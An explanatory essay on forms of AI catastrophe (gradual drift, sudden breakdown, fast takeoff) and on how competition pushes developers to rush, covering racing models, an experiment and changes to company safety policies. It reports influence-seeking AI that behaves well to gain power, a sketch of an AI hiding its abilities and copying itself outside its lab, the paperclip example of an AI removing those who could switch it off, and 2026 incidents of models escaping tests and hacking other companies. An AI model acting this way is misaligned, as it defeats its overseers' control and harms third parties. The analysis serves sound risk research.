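# Gradual and sudden harms from AI deployed under competition, and how to tell them from a fast takeoff

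## What do gradual harm, sudden harm and fast takeoff mean?

Companies and states compete to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The leading systems at any given time, released or not, are called frontier models. A developer that deploys one, meaning puts it to real work, before its rivals do can win customers, revenue or military advantage. This competitive pressure may push developers to deploy AI systems before they know how to make them safe.

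Most discussion of how AI could go badly centers on three accounts. In gradual drift, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no single moment of failure. In sudden breakdown, AI systems that society depends on fail abruptly and together, even though none of them has just become much more capable. In a fast takeoff, the danger comes from the rise in capability itself, as AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, too quickly for institutions to respond and perhaps inside one laboratory.

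Arguments about these accounts often confuse how fast AI capability rises with how abruptly the harm appears. Harm can appear suddenly even when capability rises slowly, just as a bridge can rust for thirty years and then collapse in a minute.

### Alignment, proxies and deployment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant to cut the heating bill still wants a warm house. An aligned assistant turns the boiler down while everyone is at work, but a misaligned one might cut the bill by switching the boiler off in January.

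The bill in that example is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses reported crime as an example in *What failure looks like* (2019). Police can't directly count actual crimes, and the number of reported crimes falls whether officers prevent burglaries or discourage victims from reporting them. Proxies matter for AI because developers train systems by rewarding results they can score.

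Deployment can be external or internal. An AI company deploys a model externally when, for example, it sells the model to a bank to answer customers' questions on the bank's website. If the company has an unreleased model write code for its own engineers, the deployment is internal, and people outside may not know that the model exists.

### Where the three accounts came from

The fast-takeoff account is the oldest. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry about machines taking control from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" in 1966. After 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in informal writing and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out systematically. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is an AI with the harmless-sounding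 goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might remove the people who could switch it off and take their resources, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. In the usual version, a single system is the first to go through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and it gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Writers on the subject call this position a decisive strategic advantage. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord made suddenness part of the concept of an existential catastrophe when he described it as "a single decisive event".

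Christiano's 2019 post was a reply to this picture. He called the powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise a stereotype, and said that failure would probably look different. In Part I of his account, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals it can measure and does less for goals it cannot. Companies, police forces and legislatures get better at pursuing proxies until human intentions no longer steer the result. In Part II, some systems are influence-seeking, meaning that they gain or keep power because power serves whatever goal they have. Such a system behaves well as long as this brings it more influence. The break comes once society could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a model, a supplier or a trigger. Christiano called the first ending a "whimper" and the second a "bang", and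 the two parts remain the standard sources for gradual drift and sudden breakdown. He did not claim that the concerns were new, and he had not ruled out the older picture. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later history of the dispute, puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Gradual harm took longer than sudden harm to become a subject of its own. Bostrom briefly described something like it in 2002, as a long erosion of human values, and others returned to it occasionally. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave it the fullest treatment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any jump in AI capability and without AI systems coordinating to seize power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need human labour and thought,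 and AI removes that need. They also apply the word "alignment" to whole societies, so an economy can be misaligned even if every AI system in it does what its owner asked. Later classifications also treat gradual harm separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control among the catastrophic risks it analyses, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a route through catastrophe from one through a gradual loss of agency.

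Whether gradual disempowerment deserves a separate entry is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI after all or end with a few people holding all the power, which is bad but doesn't disempower everyone. If AI takes over the work, the income still goes to whoever owns the capital, and by default the owners are human. The critique gives a rough personal estimate that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The objection is more about what causes the harm and who suffers it than how fast it happens, so the harm would still be gradual if most people lost their influence to a small elite over fifteen years.

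### How fast is a takeoff?

Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on takeoff, repeats these categories.

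Christiano proposed a different test in 2018, and much of the later argument uses it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* he called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff by this test would therefore be an economic upheaval without precedent in living memory, followed by a larger one. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" can mislead in the same way, since it may mean no more than a handful of years.

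The two scales also divide the range at different points. A rise that lasts three years is moderate for Bostrom and might count as slow for Christiano. For judging whether anyone could respond in time, the important distinction is between a rise over days to months and a rise over years with large economic effects visible before the end. It is best to reserve "fast takeoff" for the first and "slow takeoff" for the second.

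Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If both are true, weaker systems will transform the world before the strongest arrive. He therefore argued that the two sides disagree about what the world will look like before powerful AI. People on his side imagine the decisive years in a world already in turmoil, while believers in a fast takeoff imagine a world much like 2018 in which somebody is about to gain an overwhelming lead.

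A test based on output misses several things, including capability itself. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI part can grow smoothly for years and still be too small to affect total output much until shortly before it overtakes everything else. World output then jumps, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test even though the technology developed slowly. Yudkowsky made a related complaint in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about takeoff speeds. He expected world output to stay on trend, giving no warning, until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and habit hold back the use of new technology even when it is ready. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if most of the delay comes from approval.

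One remedy is to measure ability directly. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a measure from the researcher Tom Davidson, the time between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast the economy adopts them, since modest improvements that everyone adopts quickly could transform an economy without any dramatic advance. It also describes a position held by neither side of the old debate, that persistent bottlenecks limit the pace of improvement however much of the research AI does. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes speed from smoothness, since a very rapid rise can follow a predictable curve and a slow one can contain surprises.

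Christiano's test also does not measure who ends up with power or whether anyone is harmed. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that even in a slow takeoff, one project could gain a decisive lead over its rivals.

### Speed of capability against abruptness of harm

Most of the well-known scenarios find a place once the two questions are apart. Several come from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, whose 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* has a two-by-two table of its own. Critch crosses the speed of takeoff with the number of competing powers. Replacing the number of powers with the manner in which harm arrives gives this:

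| | Harm appears step by step | Harm appears abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises over years** | Gradual drift: Christiano's Part I, gradual disempowerment, Critch's "production web" | Sudden breakdown: Christiano's Part II, Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" collapse, Critch's "flash war" |
| **Capability rises within days to months** | Critch's "flash economy" | The older picture: one system gains a decisive advantage |

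The production web begins with software that automates management. Firms that decline to use it fall behind, the automated firms increasingly trade with one another, and over the years they use up the farmland, water and air that people need. The flash economy is nearly the same story at a different speed. On day 1, a company releases free software for building automated trading organisations. The first five are running by day 30, and by day 90 many of them can predict human institutions very reliably. The public enjoys free houses and cheap goods for many months before finding that it cannot stop the factories. Capability rises quickly, but the damage arrives in stages. The table has the fewest examples of this combination, and few writers defend it as the most likely outcome.

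People most easily overlook sudden harm under slow progress. Kasirzadeh's name for it, "accumulative", can mislead because it suggests a gradual harm. It refers to fragility that builds up as manipulation, insecure devices, lost trust and economic disruption weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's illustration, set in 2040, the trigger is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Critch's flash war is a simpler example, in which two hostile countries let automated systems detect attacks and retaliate, and one system malfunctions. Critch classes the story as a fast takeoff, but it belongs in the upper row because it requires only that both countries have handed over the decision to retaliate, not a recent leap in ability. Sudden harm doesn't require misaligned systems either. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade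 into Doom* (2025) describes a cascade among millions or billions of AI agents, each doing exactly what its user wanted, and compares it to a stock-market flash crash that spreads beyond finance.

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Christiano saw no clean line between a proxy that fails completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. He also accepted that influence-seeking systems could win without any visible disaster. For example, a general might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Harm can also come long after AI becomes highly capable. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that superintelligence arrives smoothly and that the machines are fairly friendly, but still guesses that most biological humans die out 10 to 80 years later, as competition among the machines' successors crowds them out. The post calls the upper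 end of that range very unrealistic. Even at the lower end, a society could get through the takeoff and wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

### Why the same problems could arise inside a laboratory

Christiano's 2019 story assumes that AI has already spread through companies, police forces and ministries. The faster capability rises, the less time AI has to spread this widely. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected something closer to what he had called the stereotype of AI catastrophe. He still thought the basic problems would be essentially the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world".

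The reason is that Christiano thought both problems start with searching by trial and error for whatever scores well, which a developer does during training, before any customer sees the product. Suppose a company deploys a model internally to do safety research. If its staff can recognise convincing results more easily than correct ones, they face the same problem as someone who can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. Or suppose training has produced an influence-seeking model. It would earn more computing power and wider access by being useful to researchers, just as it would earn trust in the wider economy by being useful to clients. Christiano said explicitly that the concern is the same whether the reasoning takes place in a single computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

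In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky sketched how a fast takeoff could happen inside a laboratory, without any paying customers. A company uses a model internally on a dozen experiments, some of which help to build smaller AIs. Its engineers apply the next generation to improving itself, like the results and give it ten times the computing power. The resulting AI learns to hide its abilities and sets up a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky presented this as one possibility among many, to show that an almost equally advanced predecessor need not have had much effect on the world.

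When these failures happen inside an AI company, only a few hundred employees can notice them, rather than courts, journalists and competitors. There is also less opportunity for a warning shot, a harmful but recoverable failure that reveals a larger danger. Christiano wrote that both problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, and that he would be scared even with several years to spare.

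## Why would a developer deploy an AI system before its safety work is done?

A developer that knows its model needs more testing can still have good reason to release it now, because a rival may release one first. A simple game with invented numbers shows how.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading a new market. Each can rush or wait until its safety work is done. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer that rushes against one that waits wins 80% of the time. Rushing also creates a risk of catastrophe, in which nobody collects the prize and each developer loses L. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both wait, 10% if one rushes and 20% if both do.

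When L = 100, each developer expects 50 if both wait. If only one rushes, it has a 0.9 × 0.8 chance of winning the prize, which is worth 72, and a 10% chance of losing 100, so it expects 72 − 10 = 62. The one that waits expects 18 − 10 = 8. If both rush, each expects 40 − 20 = 20.

| Payoffs at L = 100 (A, B) | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 8, 62 |
| **A rushes** | 62, 8 | 20, 20 |

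A developer's expected payoff is 12 higher if it rushes, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore rush and expect 20 each, although they could have expected 50 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require either developer to be reckless or misinformed, since both know the odds exactly.

The outcome depends on L, the developer's loss in a catastrophe. Rushing adds 22 to a developer's expected winnings and ten percentage points to the chance of losing L. When L is above 220, the added expected loss is larger than the added winnings, so waiting is the dominant strategy and the race stops without outside intervention.

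Fear of defeat can make developers rush again. Suppose the loser is also harmed when its rival wins, as a state might be if an enemy gained a military lead. At L = 300, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does once this harm exceeds 25. If the harm is 40, two developers that both waited would expect to gain 30 each. Instead both rush, and each expects to lose 36. A developer that waited while its rival rushed would expect to lose about 41, so neither has reason to hold back alone.

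### Would a worse catastrophe stop the race?

The best-known formal model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Disaster becomes more likely as the winner gives up more safety. Adding teams or increasing hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about how capable each team is can also raise it. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that each team in this model decides only once, so none can respond to a rival that slows down.

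*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. With few firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

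Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the same cutoff. A government that restricts computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms and safer when there are many. These results come from a mathematical model, so they depend on its assumptions and don't show how often real companies behave this way.

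Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs the leader I, and the AI turns out safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader takes nearly everything. If it isn't, both states lose D. When the follower gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

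- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each state D = 100. Each state would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader can expect a gain only once V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state deploys there even though it expects a net loss. If D rises to 1,000, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top moves to 262.5.

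This result depends on Tan's assumption that a state that doesn't lead will follow, and that somebody deploys an AI with the same chance of disaster either way. In the worked game, a developer that waits lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is why L mattered there. The two models therefore differ in whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate regardless. In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the choice before a race begins. By Tan's account, they found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the popular argument that if we don't build it, our rivals will. Readers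 can enter their own estimates of the probability of doom, which is a sensible way to test the claim because the worked game is a prisoner's dilemma at L = 100 but not at L = 300.

A larger potential catastrophe can even speed up the race if each developer believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. If D, the damage from a catastrophe, is 1,000, deploying first is worth an extra 100 to that developer because it keeps the less careful rival from deploying. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

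### What does delay buy?

Waiting is useful only if it reduces the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how this could work using a hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it has not happened already. Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added up over time. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the total after twelve months is 0.12, and the chance that catastrophe has happened by then is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. At 0.1 a month, the total is 1.2 and the chance is about 70%.

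Gan's hazard has two sources. A model in use is dangerous for as long as people use it, so this danger grows with every month. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, and this danger depends on how far capability advances, not on how quickly. Knowledge from safety research reduces both:

hazard = (danger of use + danger of training × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

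Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. Without S, slowing down would make matters worse, because it adds months of use and doesn't change the total danger from training. Delay helps because it gives researchers time to learn, and what they learn makes every later model safer.

Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe during that time is 75%, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. In Gan's version, each month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the start then cuts the later hazard to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because early models are much less dangerous than late ones. The chance of catastrophe falls to 40%.

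Gan's formula also gives results for other pauses and other rates of learning. The figures below all assume a 75% risk at full speed.

| Learning during the pause | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Half of Gan's rate | 66% | 57% | 41% |
| Gan's rate | 57% | 40% | 18% |

Gan chose the learning rate so that a year's pause would reduce the risk to about 40%, matching the AI Futures Project's guess for a system of outside safety assessments. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides almost none, a pause raises the risk slightly and gives rivals time to catch up.

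The same uncertainty limits what a regulator can promise. For example, it might want to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month and delay development by no more than a year. Under the most dangerous model in Gan's scenario, without any safety knowledge, the hazard would be at least 57 times this limit. Even if companies put all their computing power into safety, the regulator could meet both goals only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

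### When could rivals slow down without a government?

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in September 2026, and leaders of other American AI companies soon supported it. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace voluntarily.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the hazard may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a lower rate β.

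Slowing down to the speed of safety costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − g)β of that back. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and suppose that the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the safe level. Slowing down then costs 1 alone and 0.5 together, which gives three cases:

- **Hazard below 0.5.** The firms race, because the danger isn't worth even the smaller, shared sacrifice.
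- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone.
- **Hazard above 1.** Pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not, because a firm facing a rival that never slows would gain by pausing for a while.

In the middle case, both firms may prefer pacing and still race. In one of the paper's examples, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps going earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A difference of only 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

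Faster progress in safety helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms hold back. Patience also helps, because patient firms care more about the larger dangers later in a race. If the hazard is low, however, firms race forever beyond the safe level, and even a small constant hazard eventually brings disaster.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can build stronger models internally and reveal them later can gain a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing breaks down if the delay between building a model and revealing it exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay.

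Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when a firm that stops can never restart. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. When each firm strongly doubts that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust in each other's rationality, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end.

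Both papers describe two firms, but the actual race has more. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms also know exactly how far safety has advanced, which no developer does today. Two companies that disagreed about whether a model was safe could both believe they were pacing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies in the 18-month scenario. If they race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule held them to the pace that is best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%.

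The gap arises because each company acting alone requires a larger safety gain to delay by a month than the three would require together. Together, they would delay another month if doing so lowered the total hazard by more than 0.0025, the reduction needed to offset the loss from receiving their profits later. A company that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard, so it requires three times as much, 0.0075. Competition to be first raises this requirement to about 0.083, because each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning by about 8%.

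Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so this result is not evidence that companies do race. The conclusion also depends on the assumed danger. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75%, but 69% if it is 25%. If that risk is below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger are enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest.

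The models differ on what one careful company can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Sharing every discovery immediately would slow it, because no company could then get ahead, but real companies publish late and keep much of their research private.

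### Do people race as the models predict?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified race. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or chose Unsafe development, moved one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

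The results did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Players' willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

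The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe. The difference was statistically significant when the analysis included first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when it excluded them (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

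The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's last move, an assumption in several of the models. But every player faced a competitor, so without a comparison group the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. The players were also not running AI companies, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the careful developer.

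### What rewards a developer for waiting?

Critics of the racing argument point out that unsafe products can be bad for business. In the worked game at L = 100, rushing loses its advantage if a lawsuit, a damaged reputation, a lost contract or anything else lowers its payoff by 12 or more. Customers who care about reliability could also reduce an early developer's chance of beating a patient rival, which the game sets at 80%. If distrust of untested products brings that chance below two-thirds, waiting dominates.

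Competition can increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment (2026)* models firms that build products on a shared provider's AI and compete on safety. They generally invest more in it than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves less money for safety, so overall it can either raise or lower investment in safety. The model may describe companies selling AI customer service better than laboratories racing to build AGI, where the reward for being first is much larger.

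Commercial pressure to make a system safe also depends on who gets hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces and liability together work reasonably well for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own users. A bank whose chatbot invents account balances will lose customers. But if an AI system disables a hospital in another country, the people harmed aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

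Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little to pay the damages it owes. In the worked game, suppose a developer that rushes must pay damages after a catastrophe. If its rival waits, damages must exceed 120 to make rushing worse than waiting. A developer with only 80 to lose would still expect 54 from rushing, against 50 from waiting.

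Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because AI companies share a reputation. After an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public might turn against all developers, including careful ones. The careless developer would then bear only part of the damage to reputation, and careful developers would gain little from their care. Trout, who works in AI insurance at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer that has its own reasons to check on them.

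Tan proposes making developers deposit money before they deploy, which they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. Because the penalty is for skipping certification and not for causing damage, it doesn't depend on a court surviving the catastrophe. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, which nobody could afford if the catastrophe were global. Smaller deposits would shrink the region.

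Sharing the prize would also delay deployment in Tan's model. In the earlier example, with D = 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the value would make a state wait until deployment was worthwhile for both sides together. But a state that had just won might not honour that promise.

### Why the incentive fits all three accounts

The worked game does not specify what L stands for. In gradual drift, it could be the influence people lose as institutions hand their work to AI. An insurer might automate its claims department before checking what the system optimises, because competitors have already cut their costs. In sudden breakdown, power companies might all adopt the same control software without testing it enough, because their competitors have cut costs too. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory might let a model work on its successor before finishing the model's safety tests, because a rival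 could be only weeks behind.

Evidence that developers cut testing short would therefore make all three accounts more plausible without favouring any of them. If each account implied a 90% chance of such behaviour, someone who thought gradual drift twice as likely as a fast takeoff should still think so after seeing it.

Developers who skip the same tests may still have different reasons for rushing. Slow harm is a weaker deterrent because people tend to give less weight to losses in the distant future. If a developer discounts the future at 5% a year, a loss of 300 that arrives in ten years counts for only about 184 today. That is below the limit of 220, so the race resumes. If a fast takeoff seems close, a developer may instead rush to be first, since the first developer might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

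## Has competition in fact led AI companies to cut safety work short?

To some extent it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies so that they can relax them if a rival is careless, and Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for the change. There is weaker evidence that either company rushed a particular test because a rival was close. But both companies stopped some training for weeks in 2026, so they have not always put speed first.

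In the best-known complaint about rushed tests, the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch on schedule that May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI may have hurried to get ahead of Google, but companies also rush to meet deadlines that have nothing to do with rivals.

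In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned further reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. Some of the reduction could be due to efficiency, since OpenAI was by then using automated tests alongside in-depth reviews, and automated tests take less time than having people probe a model by hand.

### How have the companies changed their promises?

Each company has a voluntary safety policy that links dangerous abilities to the safeguards a model must have. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might need filters that block such requests. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" the requirements in its policy, the Preparedness Framework, if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed and to make any adjustment public. It also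 promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards on the protective side.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism. It is only a permission, and adopting it did not remove any safeguard. But if several companies had such a clause, one developer's carelessness could spread, because each company that relaxed its rules would give the next a reason to do the same.

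These policies also let a company decide when its own promises apply. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. When Nolan (2026) described the dispute at the end of July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident qualified.

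Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the promise covered both development and deployment. In October 2024 the company still described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

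The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists protections it recommends for the whole industry, but Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Earlier policy | February 2026 policy |
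|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Wait for adequate safeguards | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Wait for adequate safeguards | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Wait for adequate safeguards | No promise to delay |

Competitive pressure is strongest in the last row. Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its policy in response to a race it expected, and did not claim that a rival had already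 forced it to skip anything. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Competition was not the only reason for the new policy. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no single company could build some of the protections it had planned. RAND had judged the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

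Any of these problems could have led to a weaker policy without a race. We would expect a company under competitive pressure to weaken its policy while rivals advance, but the timing does not prove that competition was the cause. The content of the new promises is better evidence. Unclear tests might be a reason for vaguer thresholds, but not for ending Anthropic's duty to delay when it loses its lead.

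Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those the company abandoned. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The wording supports the critics on one point. The old policy contained no exception for competition, since by Anthropic's own account it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

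The same policy also provides some evidence that companies compete on safety. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. The 2026 version adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and a separate trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway.

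### Did the companies stop when something went wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in summer 2026. OpenAI stopped for two weeks after its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, puts OpenAI's pause in August, but it may have begun earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late July that the breach had forced the company to pause training.

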